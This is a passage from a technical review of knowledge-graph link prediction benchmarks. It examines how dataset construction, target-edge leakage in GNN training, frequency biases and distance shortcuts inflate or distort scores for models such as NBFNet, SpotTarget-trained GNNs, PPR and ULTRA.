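The pattern doesn't hold within the training set, where a pair of entities can have several relations. The GNNs learn it instead from a training setting called remove-one-hop, which hides all other direct links between two entities while the model learns a fact about them. True facts then never appear with another direct link between their entities, but false candidates still can. The original NBFNet and A\*Net configuration files turn the setting on for FB15k-237 and off for WN18RR.

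In a second toy graph, every student who asked a professor a question got an answer. The model has to predict whether the professor also answered Anna, who asked a question, or Bernd, who didn't. NBFNet and A\*Net ranked Anna higher every time with the setting off, but NBFNet ranked Bernd higher in all ten runs with it on.

For FB15k-237 itself, Betz and colleagues made two changes at test time. In one, they deleted every candidate already linked to the query entity, which makes any model follow the pattern. In the other, they linked the query entity to the correct answer with a randomly chosen relation. The table gives MRR.

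| Model | Unchanged | Linked candidates deleted | Link to the answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.360 | 0.385 | – |
| NBFNet, remove-one-hop on | 0.416 | 0.417 | 0.287 |
| NBFNet, remove-one-hop off | 0.371 | 0.415 | 0.454 |
| A\*Net, remove-one-hop on | 0.412 | 0.415 | 0.256 |
| A\*Net, remove-one-hop off | 0.370 | 0.411 | 0.406 |

Deleting linked candidates barely helps the GNNs trained with remove-one-hop, as expected if they already scored those candidates lower. The last column shows the effect of adding a link that points straight to the correct answer. This improves both GNNs when remove-one-hop is off but makes them much worse when it is on. Adding two random links elsewhere barely changed NBFNet's score (0.410), so the drop isn't a general effect of disturbing the graph.

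Betz and colleagues estimate that the two negative patterns explain about half of the GNNs' advantage over the rules. For FB15k-237, they compare the rules' gain of 0.025 with NBFNet's lead of 0.056 over the rules. They call this method conservative, and the table supports a higher figure. Turning off remove-one-hop cuts NBFNet's lead by about 80%, from 0.056 to 0.011. The two results differ because deleting linked candidates helps NBFNet without remove-one-hop more than it helps the rules.

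Validation scores don't reveal any of this, because the exclusion covers the validation set too. A researcher who trains NBFNet both ways and keeps the version with the better validation score will very probably keep the one that penalises links. That version could do worse on a real graph, where someone's home city is often on record before their workplace. The experiment can't show how much worse, because the added links had random relations. Betz and colleagues call the pattern unrealistic and artificial, and say it is unclear whether a user should turn the setting on.

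The exclusion also affects comparisons between types of model. An embedding model doesn't read the training graph at test time, so it can't easily exploit the pattern, and in the toy experiments ComplEx behaved like the rules. When a GNN beats an embedding model on FB15k-237, part of its lead may therefore come from the exclusion. Papers still present the exclusion only as one of the steps that made the dataset harder, as *Graph Collaborative Attention Network for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) does.

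### Answers that are usually right

Even without a twin or a telling gap in the graph, a model can often guess the answer from frequency alone. Rossi, Firmani and Merialdo (2021), in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings or Bias Graph Embeddings?*, looked for three forms of sample selection bias, meaning unrealistic patterns caused by how researchers chose the data. They removed the affected predictions from the test results of already trained models and recalculated the scores.

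A prediction has a *dominant answer* if more than 75% of the training triples with its relation share that answer. In FB15k-237, the currency of a film's budget is the US dollar in 1,164 of 1,210 training triples and 146 of 151 test triples. The models ranked the dollar first in all 146 test triples where it was correct and got the other five wrong, though five is a small sample.

A *default answer* is an answer that is correct for more than half of the entities in a relation where an entity can have several correct answers. For example, if most people in a dataset speak English as well as other languages, English is a safe guess for a language Cristiano Ronaldo speaks.

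An *implied answer* is similar to the duplicates in FB15k. The training set already joins the two entities by another relation, and more than half of the pairs joined by that relation also have the relation in question. In FB15k, for instance, the producer of a television programme is almost always its creator.

The table shows how common each bias is and what removing it does to ComplEx's Hits@1.

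| Predictions removed | Share of FB15k-237 | Hits@1 | Share of YAGO3-10 | Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.272 | – | 0.501 |
| Dominant answer | 4.4% | 0.239 | 2.8% | 0.487 |
| Default answer | 5.5% | 0.241 | 0.1% | 0.501 |
| Implied answer | 0% | 0.272 | 51.2% | 0.232 |
| All three | 9.8% | 0.205 | 54.1% | 0.186 |

On FB15k-237, about a third of the correct answers that ComplEx ranks first come from the affected tenth of the predictions. TransE depends on these predictions slightly more, and its Hits@1 falls from 0.217 to 0.153 without them. AnyBURL, which mines explicit rules, loses about as much as ComplEx. Rossi and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the data rather than in any one learning method.

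The absence of implied answers in FB15k-237 has been attributed to the removal of inverse and equivalent relations. But an implied answer needs a training link between the two entities, and the exclusion rule leaves no test pair with one. The count would therefore be zero whether or not the 237 relations still overlap.

Removing easy questions will lower any model's score, so the drops don't prove that the models learned something wrong. If nearly all films had dollar budgets, guessing dollars would be sensible. But link prediction datasets usually consist of the most-mentioned entities in a larger graph, and Rossi and colleagues note that the ones drawn from Freebase mostly contain Americans. Someone filling gaps in the full graph would presumably find more budgets in rupees and yen than the test set contains.

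WN18RR has none of the three biases by these definitions, but its scores depend heavily on the symmetric relations that Dettmers and colleagues left in. Without the test predictions that those relations give away, ComplEx's Hits@1 drops from 0.443 to 0.161 and AnyBURL's from 0.458 to 0.184. Rossi and colleagues wonder whether anyone could work out the remaining answers. If even a person with the whole training set couldn't infer a missing fact, a low score on it is weak evidence about the model.

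### Test questions with a known derivation

A random split doesn't ensure that the training set contains enough information to answer a test question. In *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023) therefore build the test questions from rules. Every test fact must be the conclusion of a known rule whose premises are in the training set. The training set must also contain other examples of the rule, with both premises and conclusion, so that a model has a chance to learn it.

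Their illustration uses the rule that a colleague's colleague is also a colleague. In the training set, Alex is a colleague of Bob, Bob of John, and Alex of John, which is a complete case of the rule. Ada is also a colleague of Eve, and Eve of Lucy. The test is whether Ada is a colleague of Lucy.

Liu and colleagues also require the benchmark's false facts to catch a model that has learned a simpler rule than the intended one. For example, if x is a parent of y and gave birth to y, then x is y's mother. A model might ignore the second condition and treat every parent as a mother. Evaluators usually make false facts by swapping in a random entity, which will hardly ever pair a father with his own child, so the test rarely exposes this mistake. Liu and colleagues instead delete conditions from their rules, apply the shortened rules to the graph and use the wrong conclusions as false facts.

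They built 37 benchmarks in this way, 31 of them from the graphs behind FB15k-237 and WN18RR, and tested eight systems. Their program generates rules from templates without checking whether they make sense, so a rule might be that whoever speaks something is located in it. This is deliberate, because the aim is to test whether a system can learn a pattern from examples.

The choice of false facts greatly affected the scores. On rules where two relations between the same entities together imply a third, the systems' average AUC was 96.0% when the false facts came from random swaps and 85.6% when they came from shortened rules. The systems were generally better at simple patterns, such as symmetry and inversion, than at rules with several conditions.

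AnyBURL's results are the easiest to diagnose because its rules are readable. It reproduced none of the benchmark's rules with three conditions linking three entities, because its syntax doesn't allow them. Yet its own rules implied 99.5% of them, because it had learned shorter rules that predict the same facts and others besides. On the hardest pattern, which has four conditions, it accepted 99.9% of the true facts in the FB15k-237 version. It would have looked almost perfect on a test made up only of true facts, but only 57.9% of the facts it accepted were true.

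A model may answer a question correctly without using the known rule behind it. RotatE can't represent a rule by which one relation implies another but not the reverse, yet it reached an AUC of 91.9% on such rules in the FB15k-237 version and 98.8% in the WN18RR version. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have treated the two relations as equivalent, which gives the right answer whenever the question follows the rule in its intended direction. The results also carry over only partly to real graphs, where few missing facts follow from a rule with certainty.

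The eight systems didn't include NBFNet or A\*Net, although these benchmarks would test them well. The versions based on FB15k-237 put all 310,116 of its triples in the training set, and for several patterns the premise is a direct link between the two entities in the question. Remove-one-hop would hide those premises during training, so a GNN trained with it would probably rank the right answers low.

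## When the target edge stays in the graph the model reads

Remove-one-hop is a broad version of a precaution that any GNN needs in training. Each training triple is both a prediction target and an edge in the input graph. If the edge is still there when the model scores the triple, the model can answer by checking for it. This check gives the right answer for every training triple but is useless for a real query, where the edge is missing by definition.

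This leak can occur without a twin or inverse relation, because the graph already contains the fact to be predicted. It affects only models that read the graph, since an embedding model scores every triple from its learned vectors alone.

### One step of message passing

An invented graph has three nodes, a drug, a gene and a disease, with an edge between each pair. The target is the edge between the drug and the disease. Each node starts with an identifying vector: (1, 0, 0) for the drug, (0, 1, 0) for the gene and (0, 0, 1) for the disease. In one step of message passing, each node adds its neighbours' vectors to its own. The model then scores a pair of nodes by multiplying their new vectors number by number and adding up the products.

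With the target edge in the graph, the drug receives vectors from both the gene and the disease, so its vector becomes (1, 1, 1). The disease's vector also becomes (1, 1, 1), and the pair scores 3. Without the target edge, the drug's vector is (1, 1, 0) and the disease's is (0, 1, 1), so the pair scores 1.

The 1 that remains comes from the shared gene, which is the kind of evidence a link predictor should use. The other 2 came from the target edge, which had carried the disease's vector to the drug and the drug's vector to the disease. The same holds for any two different nodes in a graph treated this way:

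score = (number of shared neighbours) + 2 × (1 if an edge joins the pair, otherwise 0)

If false training pairs share at most one neighbour, they score 0 or 1, while every true pair scores at least 2. A cut-off of 1.5 then classifies the whole training set correctly. But if a drug treats a disease and shares one gene with it, and the graph has no recorded link between them, the pair scores 1 and is wrongly classified as false.

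A misplaced cut-off would not worsen a ranking metric, because neither the missing facts nor the false candidates get the extra 2 points. The lasting damage is to the trained weights that real GNNs use in place of these bare sums. Once the edge alone separates true pairs from false ones, the training error is close to zero whatever weight the shared gene has, so the model may never learn that shared genes matter.

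### Always adding or always removing the edge

*FakeEdge* (Dong, Tian and colleagues, 2022) treats this as dataset shift, in which the training and test data follow different distributions. It compares a training neighbourhood with a test neighbourhood that is identical except that the target link is missing. A single round of message passing can produce different representations for the two, so what the model learned about the first may not apply to the second.

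In their notation, **h** is the feature that the model computes from the surroundings of a pair, y is 1 for a true pair and 0 for a false one, and e is 1 if the graph contains an edge between the two nodes. A feature is *edge-invariant* if

p(**h**, y | e) = p(**h**, y)

A feature is edge-invariant if the joint distribution of feature and label is the same whether or not the edge is in the graph. Dong and colleagues prove that an edge-invariant feature rules out dataset shift, provided that training and test pairs differ in no other relevant way. A random split roughly meets that condition, while a split by date may not. The number of shared neighbours is edge-invariant, since an edge between two nodes doesn't change which neighbours they share, but the score in the three-node example is not.

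FakeEdge offers four remedies:

- Edge Plus puts an edge between the two nodes of every pair, true or false, in training and in testing.
- Edge Minus removes the edge wherever there is one.
- Edge Mean computes the feature both ways and takes the average.
- Edge Att also computes both, but learns through an attention mechanism how much weight to give each.

Adding the edge to every pair stops the leak, because the edge then carries no information about which pairs are true.

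Dong and colleagues tested the remedies with six models on 11 graphs, including three citation networks and a network of US airlines. They held out 5% of the links for validation and 10% for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The table gives AUC in percent for three of the models, before and after Edge Minus. GCN is a standard GNN that combines the vectors of all of a node's neighbours, SAGE samples a fixed number of neighbours, and WalkPool builds its features from random walks around the pair.

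| Graph | GCN | GCN, edge removed | SAGE | SAGE, edge removed | WalkPool | WalkPool, edge removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.9 | 92.0 | 89.1 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Citeseer | 77.1 | 90.3 | 87.8 | 90.1 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Pubmed | 81.6 | 97.9 | 95.0 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 98.4 |
| USAir | 94.1 | 97.2 | 96.6 | 97.5 | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| NS | 96.9 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| PB | 93.2 | 95.5 | 94.1 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
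| Yeast | 93.8 | 97.9 | 97.1 | 98.1 | 96.8 | 98.3 |
| C.ele | 88.8 | 89.5 | 87.6 | 90.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Power | 76.3 | 85.4 | 79.4 | 85.6 | 82.4 | 91.3 |
| Router | 60.7 | 96.1 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 87.5 | 97.4 |
| E.coli | 95.4 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 95.0 | 98.7 |

GCN improves on every graph, with gains ranging from 0.7 points on C.ele, which is within the variation between splits, to 35 points on Router. (The paper's text reports gains of 2% to 11% for this group of models, which understates the gains in its table.) The choice of remedy hardly matters for GCN on Cora, where all four score between 91.9 and 92.1. It matters more for SAGE on Router, which scores 96.5 when the edge is always added and 92.9 when it is always removed.

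The Edge Minus results are the most useful for working out the cause. Test links are already absent from the graph, so both versions of GCN read the same graphs at test time. They differ only in training, so the seven-point difference on Cora must come from what the model learned there. Edge Plus is harder to interpret because the added edge can also help the model distinguish two nodes with identical surroundings, to which an ordinary GNN gives the same vector. This probably contributes little, since Edge Plus and Edge Minus usually do about equally well.

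Dong and colleagues also tested for the shift directly. They trained a small classifier to identify whether GCN's features for a true pair came from the training set or the test set. The classifier separated the two sets well when the target edge had stayed in the graph during training, but poorly after any of the remedies.

SAGE initially outperformed GCN on all of the 11 graphs except C.ele. Dong and colleagues suspect that its sampling helps by accident, because a random sample of a node's neighbours sometimes omits the other end of the target edge. They attribute WalkPool's lack of improvement on Cora and Citeseer to its pooling step, which already uses the graph both with and without the edge. Depth may make the problem worse. On Cora, Edge Att improved another GNN, GIN, by 2.8% with one layer of message passing, 4.7% with two and 9.8% with three, although on Power the gain peaked at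 two layers. A plausible reason for the larger gains on Cora, which the paper doesn't test, is that the target edge affects the vectors of more nodes in a deeper network.

The missing edge can hurt even a formula with no trained weights. Preferential attachment scores a pair by multiplying the two nodes' numbers of neighbours. On Router its AUC was 48.2%, slightly worse than guessing, and Edge Plus raised it to 74.0%. This is probably because many nodes in Router have only one link. If that link goes into the test set, the node has no neighbours left and every pair containing it scores zero, however well connected the other node is. Adding one to both counts makes the score depend on the other node's connections again.

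All 11 graphs have only one type of edge, so these results don't directly apply to knowledge graphs, where an edge's type can also leak the answer.

### Nodes with few neighbours

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pitfalls in Link Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* that removing every target edge in training also removes evidence the model could use for other predictions. Large GNNs train on batches of many target edges that share one input graph, so the target of one prediction is also evidence for others in the batch. In their example, removing all four target edges from a small graph splits it into three pieces and leaves one node with no neighbours. Training on one target at a time would avoid this, but it would be slow and unstable.

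They distinguish three problems with leaving target edges in the graph. *Overfitting* occurs when the model memorises that the training edges exist and ignores the features and structure around them. *Distribution shift*, which FakeEdge addresses, occurs when target edges are present in training but absent in testing. Both of these problems make the model worse. *Test leakage* occurs when the test edges are in the graph during testing, which inflates the published score.

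Their remedy, SpotTarget, removes every test edge at test time but is selective in training. It removes a target edge between nodes u and v only if

min(d_u, d_v) < δ

where d is a node's number of neighbours and δ is a threshold of 10 or 20. A node with one neighbour receives all its messages through the target edge, whereas a node with 100 neighbours receives 1% of them that way. Zhu and colleagues back this up with a theorem: removing one edge changes the influence of other nodes more when the affected node has few neighbours. The proof assumes an untrained network, so it describes where the leak has the most room to act and not what a trained model does with it.

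The evidence for the rule is mixed. In tests of four models on three fairly dense graphs, SpotTarget did better than leaving the target edges in for nine of the 11 usable combinations. Most of its gains were small, and one of its two losses was larger than most of the gains. In that case, a version of GCN fell from 43.0% to 39.6% on Hits@50 in a graph of scientific collaborations. Removing the same share of target edges at random did better than SpotTarget in four of the 11 combinations, although Zhu and colleagues write that SpotTarget is consistently better. They also tried both values of δ and reported the better one, which gives their method an extra chance to do well.

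The 15-fold improvement in the abstract comes from a sparse graph of Amazon search queries and matching products. On this graph, SAGE's MRR rose from 0.044 to 0.659, and two other GNNs rose from 0.060 and 0.171 to about 0.69. But 99.5% of the edges touch a node with fewer than five neighbours, so the rule removes nearly all of them. The result therefore strongly supports removing target edges, but it provides no evidence for removing them selectively.

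The table shows SAGE's MRR on a large citation network. Test edges are grouped by the number of neighbours of the endpoint that has fewer.

| Target edges removed in training | All test edges | Fewer than 10 | Fewer than 5 | Exactly 2 | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.821 | 0.788 | 0.695 | 0.470 | 0.275 |
| All | 0.815 | 0.792 | 0.739 | 0.601 | 0.486 |
| Random selection | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.723 | 0.552 | 0.415 |
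| SpotTarget's selection | 0.822 | 0.793 | 0.739 | 0.615 | 0.515 |

In the last column, leaving the target edges in the graph cuts the score by almost half. SpotTarget's lead over removing all of them, 0.515 against 0.486, is not much larger than the variation between its three runs (0.025), but its lead over leaving them in is far larger. In the "All test edges" column, however, the leak seems harmless, and removing every target edge even seems to lower the score slightly.

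Test leakage is easier to measure, because it only requires putting the test edges back. In the collaboration graph, this raised SAGE's Hits@50 from 57.6% to 83.8%. It raised the score of SEAL, which extracts and classifies the subgraph around each pair of nodes, from 55.2% to 99.9%. SEAL is probably more affected because the target edge sits in the middle of every subgraph it reads, while SAGE must detect the edge's contribution in two vectors that also summarise other neighbours.

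These mistakes are easy to make. When Zhu and colleagues wrote their paper, PyTorch Geometric, one of the two main software libraries for GNNs, did not support removing target edges from training batches. The official examples for the other, DGL, had omitted this removal for the library's first four years. Zhu and colleagues add that most papers don't mention whether they removed the edges, so readers often can't tell which published scores the problem affects.

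### Direct edges in NBFNet

In knowledge graphs the target edge also has a type, and that type matches the relation in the query. NBFNet makes the consequence easy to see because its scores come from paths. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks*, a different group from SpotTarget's, represent a pair of entities u and v, for a query relation q, by combining every path between them:

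**h**_q(u, v) = ⊕ over all paths from u to v of [ **w**_q(e₁) ⊗ **w**_q(e₂) ⊗ … ⊗ **w**_q(e_k) ]

Here **w**_q(e) is a vector for edge e that depends on the query, ⊗ combines the edges along a path, and ⊕ combines the paths. Katz's index, an older measure that counts paths and gives long ones less weight, is the special case where the two operations are ordinary multiplication and addition. NBFNet learns its operations from data. Each round of message passing outward from u extends the paths by one edge, so NBFNet doesn't have to list them one by one, which would take too long because their number grows exponentially with length.

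If (drug, treats, disease) stays in the graph while NBFNet trains on that fact, the correct disease receives a message along a "treats" edge in the first round, and an incorrect disease does not. The model can score the pair from that message alone, so the longer paths through genes add nothing during training. In a real query, the direct edge is missing and the model has only those longer paths to use. Removing the direct edge during training forces the model to learn from them.

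Removing only the target triple and any reversed copy would be enough to close this shortcut. Remove-one-hop drops direct edges of every relation, so it also removes twins such as "approved_for". Removing the other relations' edges led NBFNet to avoid linked candidates on FB15k-237. This side effect could not appear in FakeEdge's graphs, because they have only one kind of link and a false pair therefore has no direct edge to remove.

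### When a node's vector reveals its edge type

In the cases so far, the model detected whether an edge exists. *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, a preprint from August 2026, documents a leak in which the edge's type was the answer. Its graph represents 57,903 scientific papers, with nodes for each paper's claims and for pieces of evidence. An edge of type "supported_by" or "challenged_by" joins a claim to each piece of its evidence. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier on top of a finished model's vectors, to predict whether a piece of evidence supports or challenges its claim. The probe's AUC fell from 1.0000 to 0.8535 when they masked those edges in both directions.

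The GNN had separate weights for each relation, a common way for GNNs to distinguish relations in knowledge graphs. Each of the 373,438 evidence nodes had exactly one of two kinds of edge, "supported_by" (251,922) or "challenged_by" (121,516). According to the study, an evidence node's vector was therefore its own text features passed through one of two linear maps, and the probe only had to detect which map had been used.

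Suppose each piece of evidence has a single number as its feature instead of a vector, and the weights for "supported_by" multiply it by 2 while those for "challenged_by" multiply it by −1. A feature of 3 becomes 6 if the evidence supports its claim and −3 if it challenges it. As long as the original features are positive, the sign gives the answer regardless of the evidence's content. The study's features had 384 numbers each, which gives a classifier many more ways to tell the two relations apart.

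Masking has to cover both directions because GNNs often add a reversed copy of each edge so that messages can travel both ways. If masking removes only the edge from claim to evidence, the reversed copy can still carry the edge's type to the probe, much as a reversed triple gives away the answer in FB15k.

Without the leak, the GNN did worse than a classifier given the raw text features of the claim and the evidence, which scored 0.9561. A classifier that used only the similarity between the two texts scored 0.8539. The GNN's vectors were therefore less useful for this task than the features it started from, yet they had produced a perfect score when the target edges were left in the graph.

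None of these scores is a good measure of scientific reasoning. About 26% of the challenging evidence was exact duplicates of placeholder text, with one string appearing 3,031 times, while the supporting evidence had almost none. Even a score obtained with the target edge removed may therefore largely measure how well a model detects placeholder text. The share of duplicates also exceeded the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance for a usable target. The problem doesn't affect the comparison between 1.0000 and 0.8535, since both scores used the same evidence.

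The study concludes that, with typed relations, this kind of leakage comes from the schema (the graph's set of node and relation types) rather than from the split. It is right that reshuffling the data would not help, because each piece of evidence has only one edge, which goes with it wherever it lands and determines its vector. The researchers had expected claims from the same paper to leak information if they fell on both sides of the split, but keeping each paper's claims together changed the AUC by only 0.0003.

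The conclusion is slightly too strong. Masking removed the leak without changing the schema, so the schema makes the leak possible, but the leak occurs only when the target edges stay in the input graph. The graph was also an extreme case, because each evidence node has only one edge, and that edge's type shapes the node's whole vector. The vector of a drug with 50 edges of a dozen types would reveal much less about any one edge, which is why SpotTarget focuses on nodes with few neighbours. The probe's task was also easier than link prediction, since it involved choosing between two types for an edge already given to exist.

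### When validation catches the leak

Validation can catch this leak if the validation edges are absent from the graph when the model scores them. The leak then affects only training, so a model that relies on the target edge scores badly in validation. FakeEdge's experiments were set up this way, so the damage appears in their scores. A similar mismatch occurs in language models trained with teacher forcing, which are trained on correct preceding words but later have to continue from words they generated.

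However, a researcher can't identify the cause from a low score alone. Without a masked version for comparison, GCN's 84.9% on Cora looks respectable, and a researcher could attribute SAGE's very low MRR of 0.044 on the Amazon graph to sparse data. A wide gap between training and validation scores is a clue, but ordinary overfitting produces the same gap. Stopping training at the best validation score doesn't solve the problem. Dong and colleagues did that for every model, and GCN still lost seven points on Cora.

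An average can also hide the damage and make masking seem not worth the trouble. On the citation network, SAGE with and without SpotTarget has overall MRRs of 0.821 and 0.822, but masking nearly doubles the score for the nodes with the fewest neighbours. Those nodes may matter most to someone filling gaps in a graph, because they have the most missing.

If the validation and test edges stay in the graph during scoring, the model that best detects those edges gets the best results on both sets. SEAL's 99.9% is an example. The probe on the evidence graph had the same problem because its held-out pairs still had their edges. The study also ran a control with shuffled labels, which scored 0.4975, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. That control would score near 0.5 with or without the leak, because shuffled labels no longer match the edge types.

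Using validation edges as evidence during testing is a separate issue, because the model is no longer being tested on those edges. In a graph split by date, they would also already be known. Including them in the collaboration graph raised SAGE's Hits@50 from 48.6% to 57.6%. Zhu and colleagues leave the decision to the user.

The most direct safeguard is to inspect the graph before trusting any score. SpotTarget includes a routine that looks for validation and test edges in the input graph and deletes them, though the user can choose to keep the validation edges. This lookup would still miss an edge that records the same fact under another relation name. The evidence-graph study checked its masking by changing the features of every other node and requiring the masked evidence nodes' vectors to stay bit-for-bit identical. This test works because a masked evidence node has no edges left. Most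 entities in a knowledge graph keep other edges after masking, so their vectors should change when their neighbours do, and the researcher has to check which edges were removed instead.

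## Inductive benchmarks solved without the intended reasoning

Knowledge graphs keep gaining entities, such as new products in a shop's catalogue or new proteins in a biomedical database. An embedding model has no vector for an entity missing from its training data, so it can't make predictions about that entity without retraining. GNNs and rule learners can avoid this retraining. Researchers test them in the inductive setting, where a model trains on one graph and answers questions about a second graph that shares no entities with the first. In a harder version, some or all of the second graph's relations are new too.

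A good score is supposed to show that relational patterns transfer. The model can't have memorised anything about the people and cities in the second graph, so it seems to need general knowledge, such as that people tend to live in the city where their employer is based. *Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion with GNNs and Rules* (Anil, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2023) describes rule-based systems as a natural fit for the test because rules can express such knowledge directly. However, GNNs such as NBFNet score considerably higher than rule-based systems.

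Benchmark makers usually cut the training and test graphs from an older dataset, using a procedure Teru, Denis and Hamilton introduced in 2020. They pick a few entities at random, collect the entities within two steps of each (at most 50 per step) and keep the triples that join them as the training graph. They then delete that graph from the dataset and repeat the process on the rest to get the test graph. A tenth of the test graph's triples become the questions. The best-known benchmarks were cut this way from FB15k-237, WN18RR and NELL-995, with four versions (v1 to v4) for each dataset. NELL-995 is a noisier graph that software extracted from text.

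Scores from different papers are often not comparable. The original tests ranked the right answer against only 50 random entities, so random guessing would put it in the top ten about 20% of the time. On FB15k-237 v1, Anil and colleagues measured a Hits@10 of 84.5% for NBFNet with 50 random entities and 61.6% when every entity in the test graph was a candidate. They also found that several teams had used the validation and test triples in different ways.

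### Ranking by distance alone

Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang (2024), in *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*, found that a formula with nothing to learn comes close to the best trained models on many of these benchmarks. Personalized PageRank (PPR) scores entities by the movements of an imaginary walker who starts at the entity named in the query. At each step the walker jumps back to the start with probability α, and otherwise follows a random edge in either direction, whatever its relation. An entity's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run:

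**pr**_s = α [**x**_s + (1 − α)W**x**_s + (1 − α)²W²**x**_s + …]

The vector **x**_s places the walker at the query entity s, and each multiplication by W moves the walker one random step. With α = 0.15, two-step walks have a weight of 0.85², or 0.72, and five-step walks have a weight of 0.44 (leaving out the common factor α). Nearby entities therefore tend to score higher.

Suppose the hidden fact is that Marie lives in Paris. The invented graph has six edges: Marie works at a laboratory, the laboratory is in Paris, Marie is married to Pierre, Pierre lives in Paris, Paris is in France, and Lyon is in France. Half of the two-step walks from Marie end in Paris, because both the laboratory and Pierre lead there. Lyon is four steps away, and only one four-step walk in twelve ends there. Over walks of every length, Paris scores highest apart from Marie herself, at 0.195, followed by the laboratory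 and Pierre at 0.186 each, France at 0.087 and Lyon at 0.037.

PPR would give the same ranking for any other question about Marie. If the question were which country she is a citizen of, Paris would still rank first and France fourth. Such a method seems unlikely to do well at link prediction, and it doesn't do well on the full FB15k-237. The table gives Hits@10 in percent, averaged over each group of datasets.

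| Dataset | New in the test graph | Best trained model | PPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | nothing | 66.6 | 2.7 |
| Four cut from FB15k-237 | entities | 66.2 | 42.7 |
| Four others cut from FB15k-237 | entities and relations | 29.6 | 21.4 |
| WN18RR | nothing | 59.9 | 46.2 |
| Four cut from WN18RR | entities | 73.4 | 66.0 |
| Four cut from Wikidata | entities and relations | 24.4 | 19.8 |

On ILPC-Large, another inductive benchmark, PPR beat the best trained model, 22.5% to 14.6%. Shomer and colleagues put the average gap between PPR and the best model at 25% to 29%. To get those figures from their tables, one has to divide each gap by the mean of the two scores and count PPR's win on ILPC-Large as a gap too. Relative to the best model's score, PPR falls short by about 15% where only the entities are new and 22% where the relations are new as well, so the finding is stronger than they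 claimed.

To find the cause, Shomer and colleagues compared the query entity's distance to the right answer with its distance to the false candidates. Across 25 datasets, the difference between the two average distances correlated at 0.87 with PPR's Hits@10. In FB15k-237, false candidates are on average 0.46 steps farther away than right answers. In the four datasets with new relations that other researchers derived from FB15k-237, the difference is 2.42 steps.

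The cutting procedure widens the difference because it deletes many edges before it samples the test graph. Related entities usually have several short paths between them, so they stay close when some of those paths are deleted. An unrelated pair may have only one short path, and without it the next-shortest can be much longer. In FB15k-237 v4, true pairs two steps apart have three times the PPR score of false pairs at the same distance.

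Changing the settings of the procedure doesn't solve the problem. Shomer and colleagues created 51 more datasets from FB15k-237, varying the number of starting entities and the cap on neighbours. PPR's Hits@10, averaged over the datasets with the same settings, ranged from 16.6% to 40.8%. The lowest value came with a training graph of 7,599 triples, less than a tenth of the number under the default settings.

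### Do the trained models use distance?

PPR's high scores show that distance is enough to answer many of the questions, but a trained model could reach similar scores by other means. Shomer and colleagues' rebuilt datasets provide some evidence about whether trained models rely on distance. They used clustering algorithms to divide each source graph into communities with many internal edges and few edges between them, then trained on one community and tested on others. Few short routes run between communities, so separating them barely changes the distances within each one.

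PPR's Hits@10 fell by about 43% on average across the three source graphs that allow a comparison. The paper's figure of 78% is how much higher the old scores are than the new ones. The table compares the old and rebuilt datasets for two of these graphs. RED-GNN works much like NBFNet, Neural LP learns rules, and NodePiece and InGram build vectors for unseen entities.

| Model | WN18RR, old | WN18RR, rebuilt | FB15k-237, old | FB15k-237, rebuilt |
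|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | 66.0 | 45.1 | 21.4 | 10.8 |
| Neural LP | 67.6 | 26.4 | 16.2 | 20.0 |
| NodePiece | 29.8 | 17.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| InGram | 49.9 | 23.0 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
| RED-GNN | 70.6 | 50.3 | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| NBFNet | 72.2 | 52.5 | 24.8 | 26.9 |

Shomer and colleagues conclude that removing the shortcut greatly lowers performance. The WN18RR results fit that conclusion, but most of the FB15k-237 results don't. They report an average fall of 9.5% on FB15k-237, but that average includes PPR itself. Without PPR, the fall is 1.5%, and three of the five trained models improve. If NBFNet had depended heavily on distance there, the change that halved PPR's score should have lowered NBFNet's score too. The old and rebuilt datasets also differ in size and in their mix of relations, so neither comparison isolates the effect of distance.

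Rebuilding the datasets changed which model looked best. InGram, which its developers designed to handle new relations, led on the old FB15k-237 datasets with new relations but scored below both RED-GNN and NBFNet on the rebuilt ones.

The rebuilt datasets keep any shortcuts present in the source graph. On one of the two test graphs from WN18RR, PPR still scores 66.2%, compared with 75.5% for NBFNet. On two test graphs from Hetionet, a biomedical graph, PPR scores 3.2% and 2.2% while NBFNet scores 72.8% and 77.2%, so distance can't explain NBFNet's success there.

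Anil and colleagues found a different sign that NBFNet uses cues other than the intended patterns. They used a rule learner, AnyBURL, to split each query's candidates into those predicted by at least one rule and those predicted by none. They then ranked each group with NBFNet and placed the first group above the second. This raised NBFNet's MRR on all 12 datasets, with the largest gains on the noisy NELL-995 datasets (from 0.437 to 0.501 on v2). NBFNet had evidently been giving too high a rank to some candidates that no rule predicted, which Anil and colleagues attribute to spurious correlations. But combining two different systems often improves results, so the gain is at best weak evidence that NBFNet relies on unintended cues.

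### A model meant for any graph

The strongest claims about transfer concern knowledge-graph foundation models, which train once on a few graphs and then make predictions on others without retraining. ULTRA, the best known, has no vectors tied to particular entities or relations. It builds a second graph whose nodes are the relations of the first, and connects two relations if they meet at an entity. For example, it connects "works at" and "located in" when a person works at a laboratory that is located in Paris. A GNN then computes a vector for each relation from its connections in this second graph, and a version of NBFNet uses those vectors to answer queries on the original graph.

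*Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023) introduced ULTRA, pretrained it on WN18RR, FB15k-237 and CoDEx-Medium, and evaluated it on 57 graphs. The paper reports that ULTRA without further training (zero-shot) beats models trained on each dataset, on average and on the inductive datasets in particular.

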